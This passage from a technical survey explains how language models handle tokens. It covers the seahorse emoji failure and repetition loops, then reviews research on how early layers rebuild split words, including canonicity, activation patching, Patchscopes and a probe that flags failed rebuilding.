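The models' false belief that a seahorse emoji exists and their failure to output one have separate explanations. In an analysis quoted in *llms and the seahorse emoji*, Theia Vogel suggests that the models may have learned the belief from the many people who share it. They may also have generalised from other sea animals that do have emoji. Unicode rejected a proposal for a seahorse emoji in 2018.

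*Is there a seahorse emoji?* credits Brian Huang with an explanation of the output. When the model is asked for a seahorse emoji, its final vector combines "seahorse" and "emoji", but the unembedding has no row that matches this vector.

Suppose the vectors have just three numbers, for horse, sea and emoji, and the final vector is (1, 1, 1). A seahorse emoji with the row (1, 1, 1) would score 3. Without that row, the best scores are 2 for a horse emoji at (1, 0, 1) and 2 for a fish emoji at (0, 1, 1), so the model writes one of these. The wrong emoji then becomes part of the model's input. The model can detect the error, but another attempt fails in the same way because the seahorse row is still missing.

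The model can't build the emoji from several tokens either, as GPT-2 would with the grinning face, because a seahorse emoji has no bytes.

The diagnostic order would give different results here than for a glitch token. "Seahorse" and "emoji" are ordinary words that the model can repeat, and splitting either into different tokens should not help. The model should also be able to produce an emoji that exists and describe a seahorse in words. If changing the requested output removes the problem and changing the input tokens does not, the fault is on the output side.

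### Repetition loops and the GPT-6 report

A model can get stuck repeating any token, because each copy in the context can make another copy more likely. People sometimes mistake this endless repetition for a sign of a glitch token. In the forum thread *"are" you chewing my tokens?* (2026), a user of the code editor Cursor reports that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote "are" about 1,000 times while reasoning. "Are" is far too common in English to be under-trained, and a reply calls the repetition a known problem that also occurs in other models.

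Similar reports involve other ordinary strings. A user's post, *[Bug] Gemini 3.1 Pro leaking raw _thought blocks*, describes a loop of phrases such as "Done". In *Kimi K2.6 Enters Infinite Repetition Loop*, a user reports that the model repeated an exclamation mark until it filled its 256,000-token context. In one reply from the blog study, Opus 5 drafted a suitable answer, then wrote "Done." 27 times and "Final." 23 times, among other short lines, before giving that answer.

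A loop can also depend on the task. In *Can Editing 1 Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma 4 models looped at rates of up to 95% on long factual lists, such as the 88 constellations or the 151 original Pokémon, even when the researchers reworded the prompt or used different software to run the model. If a fault persists after rewording, a single token in the prompt is unlikely to be the cause.

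Some nonsense comes from faults outside the model. In February 2024, ChatGPT produced meaningless sequences of words, which OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces to programs that calculated incorrectly on certain GPU configurations. Running the same prompt on another provider's servers, or later on the same ones, can reveal this kind of fault.

Tang and colleagues cite a bug report about GPT-6 on OpenAI's forum, "ChatGPT 6 (High) infinite token repetition loop", but did not test the model themselves. Nobody appears to have published a tested cause for the loop. The translation tests in the previous section do link specific tokens to repeated errors in GPT-5. To show the same for the GPT-6 loop, someone would need to find a string that reliably starts it, then show that the loop stops when the model receives the same string as different tokens.

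## Evidence that early layers rebuild words from pieces

Defective tokens are rare in ordinary text, but split words are common. If a tokenizer splits "slower" into "s", "low" and "er", none of the three embeddings represents "slower", yet models usually respond as if they had received the whole word. According to the detokenization hypothesis, early layers combine the pieces into a representation of the whole word at the position of the last piece, and later layers use that representation. If this is correct, the column headed "er" contains a representation of "slower" from some layer onwards.

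### Neurons that respond to several tokens

*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "detokenization" to Elhage and colleagues, who in 2022 examined individual neurons in models they had trained. A neuron is one of the intermediate numbers an MLP computes, and it is large for some inputs and near zero for others. Some early neurons responded to "Libertarian", which the tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian". Some neurons in late layers seemed to do the reverse. One responded to the token "st" and made "rag" more likely to come next, which helps the model write "stragglers" piece by piece. These individual examples don't show how common such neurons are.

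Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched more systematically in the Pythia models. They chose 21 compounds, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose two words mean something else when they appear separately. Each word is a whole token, but as with word pieces, the model must combine the tokens to get the meaning. They used sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier to detect a phrase from the activations of at most $k$ neurons. With $k = 1$, this finds the single neuron that best predicts the phrase.

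For every compound, they found many neurons that almost perfectly distinguished it from word pairs that shared only one of its words. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest Pythia responded to "factors" after "prime". Someone who looked only at its 20 strongest responses in a sample of 10 billion tokens would have badly misjudged what it does, because 16 of them were to "he" in German words starting with "Schönhe".

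Phrases have to share neurons in this way because there are far more possible phrases than neurons. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, and even the largest Pythia model that Gurnee and colleagues studied has only about 524,000 neurons. Representing more features than there are neurons is called superposition. Suppose "social security" activates three neurons with a strength of 1 each, and every other phrase activates at most one of them, with the same strength. The sum is then 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for anything else. Only one pair of tokens can end at a given position, so responses to different pairs don't add up there. In a real Pythia layer, the sum of three neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from all other token combinations the researchers observed, although none of the three could do so alone.

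In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) proposed that language models process text in four stages, starting with detokenization. The model then builds more abstract features, turns them into predictions, and finally sharpens those predictions. To look for these stages, the researchers deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in eight GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models generally kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy, but deleting or moving the first layer did far more damage and left their predictions very uncertain.

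This damage is weak evidence for word building, because the later layers may fail only because they receive vectors unlike any they received in training. In Pythia, the first layer's MLP can't join pieces, since it receives only the current token. Lad and colleagues therefore describe the first layer as an extension of the embedding. More relevantly, they found that the share of attention going to the five preceding tokens is highest in the early layers. This would be expected if those layers collect the pieces of words, although the five preceding tokens usually include other words too. They call their evidence tentative and note that the stages overlap.

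### Telling words from nonsense

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) first tested whether a model's vectors differ between real words and meaningless sequences of the same pieces. They took 10,000 English words that Llama 2's tokenizer splits into two to four tokens, then made nonwords by shuffling the pieces between words. Each piece kept its usual place, so "ing" from "directing" would still come at the end.

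They ran the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has 32 layers, and saved the vector at the last piece of each item. They gave each new item the majority label among the four most similar vectors with known labels. Accuracy was close to chance in the first layers, rose between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% in layer 13. Three other models gave similar results.

A model might only be recognising that certain tokens often occur together. To check this, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test at the second-to-last piece of longer words, where the tokens also belong together but the word is unfinished. Accuracy reached only 61%. This supports their view that completing the word matters, but it doesn't fully rule out recognition of common token sequences, because the last piece also makes the sequence longer and easier to recognise as familiar.

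The classifier mistakenly labelled "Unitarianism" as nonsense and "nonwith" as a word. Kaplan and colleagues found that the real words it missed were often rare, so the model may not have a whole-word representation for every word in the dictionary.

### Reading the whole word at its last piece

To find out which word a vector represents, which the classifier can't show, Kaplan and colleagues artificially split single-token words into two to five pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They fed the pieces to the model after 100 tokens of the original text and searched the embedding table for the row closest to the vector at the last piece. This method is the logit lens with the embedding table in place of the unembedding, because the target is the word the model has just read, not the next token.

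They also tried typos, which break a word into unfamiliar pieces. For example, "develoment" becomes "de", "vel" and "oment". The test succeeds if the closest row is the one for "development", a string that doesn't occur in the misspelt word.

Words that the tokenizer always splits have no embedding row to compare with. For these, the researchers used Patchscopes, a method that lets the model itself describe a vector:

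1. Run the model on a text and save the vector at the word's last piece after a chosen layer.
2. Give the model the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", but replace the embedding of X with the saved vector.
3. Check whether the model writes the original word.

With "unhappiness", split into "un", "h" and "appiness", the model receives one vector from the "appiness" column and has to write all three tokens.

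| Words given to Llama 2 | Method | Success at the best layers | Success in at least one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token words, split artificially | Closest embedding | Over 80%, layer 15 | 93.2% |
| Single-token words with a typo | Closest embedding | About 40%, around layer 15 | 66% |
| Words the tokenizer always splits | Patchscopes | 64%, layers 5–7 | 77.4% |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others because it uses a different method. A vector can be far from every embedding row and still be usable as an input, which may be why Patchscopes works best at a much earlier layer. In all three tests, the success rate falls again in later layers, possibly because the vector increasingly represents the next token instead of the current word. Leaving out the preceding text lowered the rates only slightly, so the model wasn't mainly guessing the word from its context.

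Patchscopes did not recover the remaining 22.6% of the naturally split words from any layer. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model may have no entry for them in its "inner lexicon", their name for the set of words it can represent as units. But Patchscopes can fail even when a vector does represent the word, as the J-lens did with "comfortable" in the first section.

### Token erasure

While the whole word becomes readable at its last piece, the separate pieces become harder to find there. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) measured this in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. For each layer, they trained linear probes, which each use one matrix to predict a token from the vector at a given position. Separate probes predicted the token at that position, each of the three tokens before it, and the token after it.

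At most token positions, the current and previous tokens became gradually harder for probes to recover through the layers. At the last token of a name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy on both tokens dropped sharply within the early layers. The drop was much weaker at the first and middle tokens of names. For single-token names, the probes could still identify the preceding token almost every time. The same sharp drop appeared at the last pieces of about 80,000 split words from Wikipedia.

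A probe can also fail because its training data contained few similar examples. Feucht and colleagues think this is unlikely here, since the first and middle tokens of the same names didn't show the drop. Phrases with and without names were also about equally frequent in the probes' training text.

"Erasure" may be too strong a word for the effect. In the same model and a similar range of layers, Patchscopes could often recover a word's complete spelling from the last piece's vector, so some information about the earlier pieces must remain. It probably changes from a record of neighbouring tokens, which the linear probes can detect, into a representation of the word from which the model can work out the spelling.

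### The erasure score

Feucht and colleagues used this effect to search text for sequences that a model seems to treat as units. At each position, they measured how far the probes' probability for the correct token dropped between layers 1 and 9. A sequence of $n$ tokens gets the score

$$\psi = \frac{D_{\text{last}} + D_{\text{in}} - D_{\text{out}}}{2n + 1}$$

where $D_{\text{last}}$ is the drop for the last token at its own position. The other two terms cover the two tokens before each position in the sequence. $D_{\text{in}}$ adds up the drops for those that belong to the sequence, and $D_{\text{out}}$ adds up the drops for those that come before it.

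Take "Calgary", which Llama 2 reads as "Cal", "g" and "ary", with illustrative drops:

| Position | Token to recover | Drop in probability |
|---|---|---|
| ary | ary | 0.8 |
| ary | g | 0.9 |
| ary | Cal | 0.7 |
| g | Cal | 0.2 |
| g and Cal | Tokens before "Calgary" (three cases) | 0.05 each |

The complete word scores (0.8 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.2 − 0.15) / 7 = 0.35. The incomplete sequence "g" and "ary" scores (0.8 + 0.9 − 0.7 − 0.2 − 0.05) / 5 = 0.15, because both drops for "Cal" are subtracted. With this penalty, the whole word scores higher than a part of it.

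The program scores every possible sequence in a document, then selects the highest-scoring ones that don't overlap. From 500 Wikipedia articles, it recovered 1,808 multi-token sequences in Llama 2 and 892 in Llama 3, counting only those it selected more than once. In Llama 2, 44.9% of these were split words or names, such as "intermittently" and "North Dakota". The top of the list also includes obvious fragments like "enn State".

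In Llama 3, only about 5% were words or names. Many others were longer phrases, including "gold medalists" and "by per capita income". Feucht and colleagues suggest that because Llama 3's vocabulary is four times as large, the model has fewer split words and more phrases to combine. The list also contains "order of the NK", so it is hard to tell whether the phrases reflect the larger vocabulary or errors in the method.

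These lists can't serve as dictionaries of what a model knows. Even in Llama 2, the sequences covered only 1.6% of the split words in the articles, and measuring the drop up to layer 5 or 13 instead of layer 9 reduced that share to 0.2% or 0.3%. There is also no independent list of a model's true units to compare them with. The average drop at the last pieces is much better supported than the score of any one sequence.

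### How attention finds the earlier pieces

Kaplan and colleagues measured the attention between the pieces of 5,571 two-token words in Llama 2. In layers 1 and 2, the second piece attended to the first significantly more than single-token words attended to the token before them. This attention then fell by up to about 90%, and from layer 3 to layer 17 it was below the level for single-token words. Most of the information from the first piece therefore seems to reach the second in the early layers.

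Kamoda and colleagues looked for the cause in the weights of the smallest GPT-2, without running the model on any text. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for the position to each token's embedding before the first layer. The attention score from position $i$ to an earlier position $j$ can therefore be split into six terms:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i W e_j^\top + p_i W p_j^\top + p_i W e_j^\top + e_i W p_j^\top}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b\,e_j^\top + b\,p_j^\top}{\sigma_j}$$

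Here $e$ is the token's embedding, $p$ is the position vector, $W$ and $b$ are weights of the attention head, and $\sigma$ is a scaling factor from normalisation. The term $e_i W e_j^\top$ compares the two tokens themselves, so the researchers could calculate it for any pair in the vocabulary.

They fixed the current token as "iens" and calculated this term for all 50,257 possible earlier tokens. In head 7, " sap" came first and "Al" second, which form "sapiens" and "Aliens" when joined to "iens". In head 4, "Liber" came first when the current token was "tarian". Names followed the same pattern, and the top matches for " Jackson" in head 7 were " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael".

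To test this beyond a few examples, they compared the scores with how often each pair of tokens occurs in OpenWebText. They used the AUROC, where 0.5 means the scores don't separate frequent pairs from others and 1 means perfect separation. Head 7 had the highest average of the twelve heads, 0.88. The lowest was 0.29, so only some of the heads seem suited to this task. The measure doesn't isolate split words, however, because many frequent pairs consist of two separate words.

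The head must also favour nearby tokens, because "sap" might occur a hundred words earlier as well. The sum of the two terms that depend only on position strongly favours nearby tokens. One term rises steadily towards the current position, and the other rises and falls in waves. On real text, head 7 attended mostly to the nearest tokens, as the weights predicted. Another term, $b\,e_j^\top$, gives rare tokens more attention in this head.

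This analysis explains how the second piece of a word can attend to the first, but not how the model combines them. It also covers only one layer of one small model. Kamoda and colleagues point out that Llama 3 and Gemma 2 lack the bias terms that part of the calculation relies on. They haven't found what reduces this attention when the current token is a complete word.

### Whether the model uses the rebuilt word

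A successful probe shows that a vector contains some information, but later layers may never use it. In the word test, the researchers' classifier decoded the vectors, and in the erasure study trained probes did. Gurnee and colleagues warn that such results provide little evidence about causes. Patchscopes is stronger evidence because the model itself decodes the vector, but only after researchers move it to another prompt. To show that the model uses the rebuilt word in the original text, researchers have to change the vector there and see whether the answer changes.

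Kaplan and colleagues found that for 70% of misspelt words, at least one MLP output could be decoded as the correct word, usually some layers before the residual stream could. They then split words such as "eating" into a stem and a suffix and removed the MLP outputs at the suffix that decoded as the whole word. This affected about 5% of the layers, or one or two of the 32. The share of words that could be read from the residual stream fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen outputs had little effect.

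That result still depends on a decoding method. A second test measured the model's own answer. The researchers split a country's name, normally one token, into two tokens and asked the model to name the country's capital.

| Condition | Correct capitals |
|---|---|
| Country name as one token | 95% |
| Name split in two | 88% |
| Split, random MLP outputs removed | 74% |
| Split, outputs that decode as the country removed | 41% |

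The difference between the last two rows is good evidence that the model uses these outputs to answer, but it doesn't prove that they only restore the name. They may also contain facts about the country, or they may be larger than average, in which case removing them would do more damage.

Kaplan and colleagues interpret the MLPs as a "soft" store from which the model retrieves words, with several layers able to contribute to the same word. Busigin and Pinter describe most of the earlier evidence as correlational or too coarse, and the results of their own interventions on single components are evidence against a discrete lookup.

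Kaplan and colleagues also tested rebuilt vectors by adding them permanently to the vocabulary. For each split word that Patchscopes could decode, they saved the vector from the earliest layer where decoding worked. They converted it into a new embedding row and a new unembedding row, using maps fitted to the existing vocabulary, and then briefly trained only the new rows. For comparison, they did the same with the average of the pieces' own rows. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 2's next-token predictions. For the added words, a prediction is correct if it is either the new token or the word's old first piece.

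| Test | WikiText | PubMed abstracts | Arabic Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| All text, original vocabulary | 52.2% | 51.7% | 53.5% |
| All text, rebuilt vectors added | 51.9% | 51.1% | 53.2% |
| All text, averaged pieces added | 47.3% | 47.9% | 21.1% |
| Added words, original vocabulary | 32.2% | 28.0% | 41.3% |
| Added words, rebuilt vectors | 28.4% | 25.9% | 41.4% |

The texts needed 10.5% to 14.5% fewer tokens, and overall accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points. The averaged rows received the same additional training but did much worse, especially in Arabic, so the rebuilt vector must contain something useful that a simple average of the pieces lacks. The English models were worse at producing the added words than at reading text that contained them. In Arabic, the model wrote the new token correctly 40.2% of the time, compared with 17.1% in WikiText. The procedure leaves out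 every word that Patchscopes could not decode, so these results don't show how the model handles those words.

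## Checking whether a split word was rebuilt

Kaplan and colleagues' success rates are averages over many words, but someone reading a trace wants to know whether the model rebuilt one particular word. Patchscopes can't settle this, because it can miss a word that the vector does represent. To test words for which the right result is known, Busigin and Pinter take a word that has its own token, split it artificially, and compare the model's vector for the split version with its vector for the single token.

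### Canonicity

They run each word twice, with nothing before it except a start-of-text token. One run uses the single token and the other uses the pieces. Canonicity is the cosine similarity between the residual stream at the last piece, $x_{\text{split}}$, and the residual stream at the single token, $x_{\text{single}}$:

$$\text{canonicity} = \frac{x_{\text{split}} \cdot x_{\text{single}}}{\lVert x_{\text{split}} \rVert\, \lVert x_{\text{single}} \rVert}$$

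For a model with $n$ layers, numbered from zero, they measure similarity at the second-to-last layer, $n-2$, or layer 30 in the 32-layer Llama 2 7B. The final layer reshapes the vector to predict the next token, so similarity there matches the model's behaviour less closely.

When a split word has high canonicity, the model usually predicts the same next token as it does after the intact word. The most likely next token was the same in 78% of cases for the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity (0.97 on average), but in only 24% for the lowest fifth (0.65 on average). A canonicity of 0.65 is therefore a poor result, even though it may look moderate on a scale that ends at 1.

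In the first section's example, "advance" and "d" failed as a split of "advanced" because Llama 2 read the "d" as the start of a new word. Busigin and Pinter list further examples, chosen from the words with the largest differences between their best and worst splits:

| Word | Best split | Canonicity | Worst split | Canonicity | Top prediction after the worst split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shown | sh · own | 0.96 | show · n | 0.29 | ights |
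| median | med · ian | 0.92 | media · n | 0.26 | ation |
| gender | g · ender | 0.98 | ge · nder | 0.36 | 8 |
| cried | c · ried | 0.92 | cr · ied | 0.29 | ie |

How sensible a split looks to an English speaker is a poor guide to whether the model rebuilt the word, and the more sensible split can be the one that fails. In "shown", the pieces "show" and "n" are a verb and its ending, but the model treats the "n" as the start of "nights".

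### Matched pairs and activation patching

To find out which components rebuild a split word, Busigin and Pinter pair a split that works with one that fails. The two splits share one piece and differ in the other.

In 6,409 pairs of split words, only the first piece differs. For example, "po" and "or" give a good version of "poor" (canonicity 0.91), while "err" and "or" give a bad version of "error" (0.48). Both words end in the same piece, so the model starts with identical vectors at the last position. Any later difference there must come from the first piece, through attention.

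In another 6,254 pairs, only the second piece differs. For example, rebuilding succeeds for "folder", split into "fo" and "lder" (0.94), but fails for "food", split into "fo" and "od" (0.51). Attention can fetch only information about "fo" in either case, so the difference must come from how the model processes "lder" and "od".

Activation patching then tests one component at a time. The experimenters run the successful split and save the component's output. They run the failed split, replace the same component's output with the saved one, and let the remaining layers finish. If the final vector moves towards the successful word, the component carried information that helps to build it. With $c$ for the similarity to the successful word's single-token vector, the result is

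$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}}$$

For example, copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer) between words with different first pieces raised the average similarity from 0.44 to 0.69. The successful splits reached 0.91, so copying closed 53% of the gap (0.25 of 0.47).

### Two stages in layer 1

When the first piece differed, that 53% was the largest effect of any single component. When the second piece differed, the same attention patch closed only 1% of the gap, and copying layer 1's MLP output closed 53%. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention brings information about the first piece to the last position, where the MLP combines it with the last piece.

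Two controls support this. Copying the attention output from an unrelated word closed only 8% of the gap. Patching also had little effect on pairs of separate words, such as "the cat" and "a cat", where it closed 6.2%, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure.

The patches also changed the model's predictions. When the first pieces differed, the failed splits gave the same top prediction as the intact successful word in 3.5% of cases before the attention patch and 27.6% after it. The successful splits reached 60.4%, so layer 1 attention is important but explains only part of the difference.

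Most of the attention signal comes from three heads, which together closed 39% of the gap; one closed 17% alone. Their outputs point only slightly towards the embedding of the whole word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053, so the attention output doesn't yet contain the finished word. Someone who decodes only that output could easily conclude that nothing had happened.

### Longer words and other models

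Words split into more pieces take more layers to rebuild. Busigin and Pinter copied the whole residual stream at the last position and recorded the first layer at which this closed 80% of the gap. In Llama 2, that layer was 2 for words of two pieces, 5 for three and 6 for six. These figures are for pairs that differ in the first piece, such as "ant · ic · ipa · tion" and "part · ic · ipa · tion". When only the middle piece of three differed, layer 3 was enough, so the distance from the differing piece to the last one also matters.

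The middle pieces pass information from the first piece to the last. Replacing the vectors at the middle positions of a successful run with those from the failed run lowered canonicity at the last piece by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. Because the middle pieces are the same in both words, the replacement can only remove what those positions had collected from the first piece. In five-piece words, replacing all the middle vectors at once did 1.6 times the total damage of replacing them separately, which suggests that the middle positions can partly compensate for each other.

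They found both stages in all twelve models they tested, but at different depths. The table shows the layer at which 80% of the gap was closed.

| Position encoding | Models | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | GPT-J, Llama 2, Gemma 2, three Pythia models | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | BLOOM | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | GPT-Neo, two GPT-2 models, two OPT models | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

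Rotary encoding rotates the vectors that attention compares, so their match depends on the distance between two tokens. ALiBi lowers attention scores as the distance grows. Models with learned absolute positions, such as GPT-2, must compute distances from their position vectors. Busigin and Pinter summarise the ranges as 1 to 5 layers for rotary models and 5 to 10 for models with learned positions.

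GPT-J and GPT-Neo are useful to compare because they share a tokenizer and training data. GPT-J uses rotary position encoding and reaches 80% at layer 1, while GPT-Neo uses learned positions and reaches 80% at layer 5. GPT-J is also much larger than GPT-Neo, but OPT-6.7B is larger than both and doesn't reach 80% until layer 10.

The proposed reason is that a head with access to relative distance can find the preceding piece at once, while a model with learned positions needs several layers. Busigin and Pinter say they haven't tested this. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) reports that attention scores weakened in longer sequences with absolute positions but stayed stable with relative ones. This is only loosely relevant because the split-word tests use sequences of a few tokens. Kamoda and colleagues also found a head in the first layer of the smallest GPT-2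 that favours nearby tokens, so a model with learned positions can do this from the first layer.

### Words given as single characters

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested rebuilding in a harsher setting. They gave three models science and common-sense questions split into single characters, then compared the vectors in each layer with the embedding table. They counted a canonical token as recovered if it was among the five best matches at any character position.

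Blocking attention between characters of the same canonical token from an early layer onwards greatly reduced accuracy, while blocking it only in later layers did much less harm. Blocking it in just the first five layers reduced the number of recoverable tokens. This agrees with the patching results on the role of early attention.

The amount of recovery is harder to interpret. These are the results on a set of easy science questions:

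| Model | Highest share of tokens recovered in any layer | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.9% | −35.8 |

Qwen had the lowest recovery but lost the least accuracy. A low recovery score can therefore mean that the method fails to read a model's vectors, and scores from different model families aren't comparable. Within a family, models with stronger recovery in the early layers tended to be more robust.

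In Llama, only about a quarter of the tokens were recoverable in the early layers, and most became recoverable much later. Yang and colleagues removed the direction of each canonical token from the vectors at its characters, starting at different layers. Starting early reduced accuracy sharply, but starting after most tokens had become recoverable made little difference. The words were therefore easiest to read in a trace at layers where accuracy didn't depend on them much.

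All three models use rotary position encoding, yet tokens became recoverable at very different depths. Although decoding and patching measure different things, this variation is a reason not to predict the depth for a new model from its position encoding alone. Yang and colleagues could not attribute the differences between model families to any single design feature.

### Does the MLP retrieve words or compose them?

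Kaplan and colleagues find that rebuilding a split word depends on MLPs, as do Busigin and Pinter. Kaplan and colleagues argue that an MLP retrieves a stored representation of the word, while Busigin and Pinter argue that it composes the word from the pieces through a continuous transformation.

Busigin and Pinter base their argument against retrieval on a scaling test, in which they multiplied the layer 1 MLP's output at the last piece by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at $\alpha = 0$ to 0.95 at $\alpha = 1$ and then declined. They argue the lack of any threshold or step rules out a discrete lookup.

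This conclusion goes too far, because the scaling happens after the MLP has produced its output. Suppose the MLP were a perfect lookup table. The residual stream is (1, 0), the table returns the stored vector (0, 1), and their sum (1, 1) is the right representation. Scaling the stored vector gives $(1, \alpha)$, whose cosine similarity to (1, 1) is

$$\frac{1 + \alpha}{\sqrt{2\,(1 + \alpha^2)}}$$

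| $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

The curve rises smoothly and then falls, even though the vector came from a lookup. The experiment shows that the later layers respond gradually to the strength of the signal, but it can't show how the MLP computed that signal.

Retrieval in an MLP need not be all or nothing either. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes the output for an input $x$ as a weighted sum:

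$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \phi(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i + b$$

Here $k_i$ is a key that matches some pattern in the input, $v_i$ is the vector stored with it, $\phi$ is the activation function and $b$ is a constant. The formula leaves out another constant inside $\phi$. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), the weight on each stored vector is graded, so a partial match retrieves a weaker copy of the vector. The "soft" lexicon that Kaplan and colleagues describe also combines several vectors to form a word. The scaling test therefore tests for a stricter kind of lookup than the one they propose.

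A more informative test would change the MLP's input in small steps, from one that produces "error" to one that produces "poor", and check whether the output changes gradually or jumps. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) ran a similar test on whole models, moving in small steps from one prompt's residual stream after the first layer to another's. The output hardly changed within certain regions and changed sharply at their borders. The experiment didn't use split words or isolate an MLP, but it shows that a model can react abruptly to a gradual change in its input.

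The two studies also differ on the layers involved. Kaplan and colleagues see the MLPs' role emerge around layers 3 and 4. Busigin and Pinter found that removing any one MLP output after layer 3 left canonicity above 0.93. But if several layers can supply the same word, removing one MLP output at a time would miss their contribution. The evidence supports a division of work between attention and MLPs, but it doesn't settle whether the MLPs retrieve the word or compose it.

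### A probe for failed rebuilding

If the early layers do most of the work, their vectors should already show whether it succeeded. Busigin and Pinter ranked split words by canonicity and kept the highest and lowest fifths. They averaged the early-layer vectors of each group at the last piece and took the direction from the failed average to the successful one:

$$\hat{d} = \frac{\mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}} \rVert}$$

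The score of a new word is the dot product of its vector with $\hat{d}$. For two-piece words in Llama 2, the probe used layer 2, where patching had closed 80% of the gap. The AUROC was 0.94 for isolated words, so a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time. A probe trained on Wikipedia sentences reached 0.97 for words in such sentences, and one trained only on isolated words reached 0.91 for new words in sentences. Across the twelve models, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences.

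These figures come from an easier task than an observer would face, because they exclude the middle 60% of the words. Many words in a real text would fall in that range, where success and failure are harder to tell apart.

### Naturally split words and other languages

The larger limitation is that Busigin and Pinter tested only English words that have a single-token version, because canonicity requires one for comparison. This excluded the rare words, technical terms and names that tokenizers normally split, and they say it is an open question whether the same mechanism handles those.

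The reference is also the model's own vector for the intact word, not an independent measure of the word's meaning. A model could represent a split word in a different but usable way and still get a low canonicity. In the lowest fifth by canonicity, about a quarter of top predictions still matched those for the intact word.

*Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) studied naturally split words in fourteen languages. Using Patchscopes, mainly on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the researchers found that models often rebuild a word in steps. When "Layla" was split into "L", "ay" and "la", they could decode "Lay" at the second piece in the first layer and "Layla" at the last piece in the fifth. This fits the relays in Llama 2, since the middle piece already holds "L" and "ay" combined.

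In languages with little training data, the method failed to recover at least a third of the candidate words, and smaller models did much worse. Some of these failures may come from Patchscopes. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model recovered fewer useful words than expected for its size. In a small hand-checked sample, nearly half of its Gujarati words had at least one layer where the model wrote reasoning text or invented instructions instead of repeating the word.

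Mehta and colleagues also used the recovered vectors to add words to the vocabulary, as Kaplan and colleagues had done. These vectors worked better than averages of the pieces' embeddings for most languages in non-Latin scripts, but the averages did best for languages in Latin script. The recovered vectors did poorly in languages the model doesn't officially support.

Their own method, FragMend, adds partial words such as "Lay" too. This gives two to three times as many new entries and shortens the text further, at some cost in accuracy:

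| Reading comprehension | Original model | Whole words added | Partial words added too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarati | 79.6% | 75.0% | 68.9% |
| Odia | 81.9% | 73.0% | 63.0% |
| Burmese | 76.0% | 72.8% | 61.6% |

The losses were smaller when the models only had to name a text's topic, and there was no loss for Gujarati. So a vector that Patchscopes can decode may preserve a word's general meaning but lack details. The new vocabulary entries can also change how the tokenizer splits other words, so the recovered vectors may not cause the whole loss.

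### Using the probe as a warning

With an open model, an observer can build the probe from a list of common words and use it to mark doubtful columns in a trace:

1. Split words that have a single token, and compute the canonicity of each split.
2. Compute $\hat{d}$ from the highest and lowest fifths, at the early layer where patching closes most of the gap.
3. Choose a warning threshold on words that weren't used in step 2, including words from the middle of the range.
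4. In the trace, score the vector at the last piece of every split word, and mark those below the threshold.

If failures are rare, most of the probe's warnings may be false. Suppose the model fails to rebuild 20 of the 1,000 split words in a text, and the probe flags 90% of the failures but also 10% of the successes. It would flag 18 real failures and 98 words that the model rebuilt correctly.

A marked word therefore needs a second check. A model sometimes writes a non-canonical split of a word that also exists as a single token. The observer can then replace the pieces with that token, run the prompt again and compare the predictions that follow. For a word that the tokenizer always splits, the observer can try Patchscopes. If Patchscopes returns the word, the warning was probably false. Otherwise the result remains uncertain, and the observer shouldn't treat values in that column as values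 for the whole word.

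## Choosing the position and layer at which to read

Even when a model has rebuilt a split word, the column under its last piece may contain information about something else. In an example from Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At "ook", a piece from the middle of "crookedly", the Jacobian lens ranked "orange" first across a range of layers. In the final layers it showed "edly", the piece the model was about to write. The readout from this column therefore depends on the layer, and in most layers it is unrelated to the painting.

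### Where a stretch of text ends

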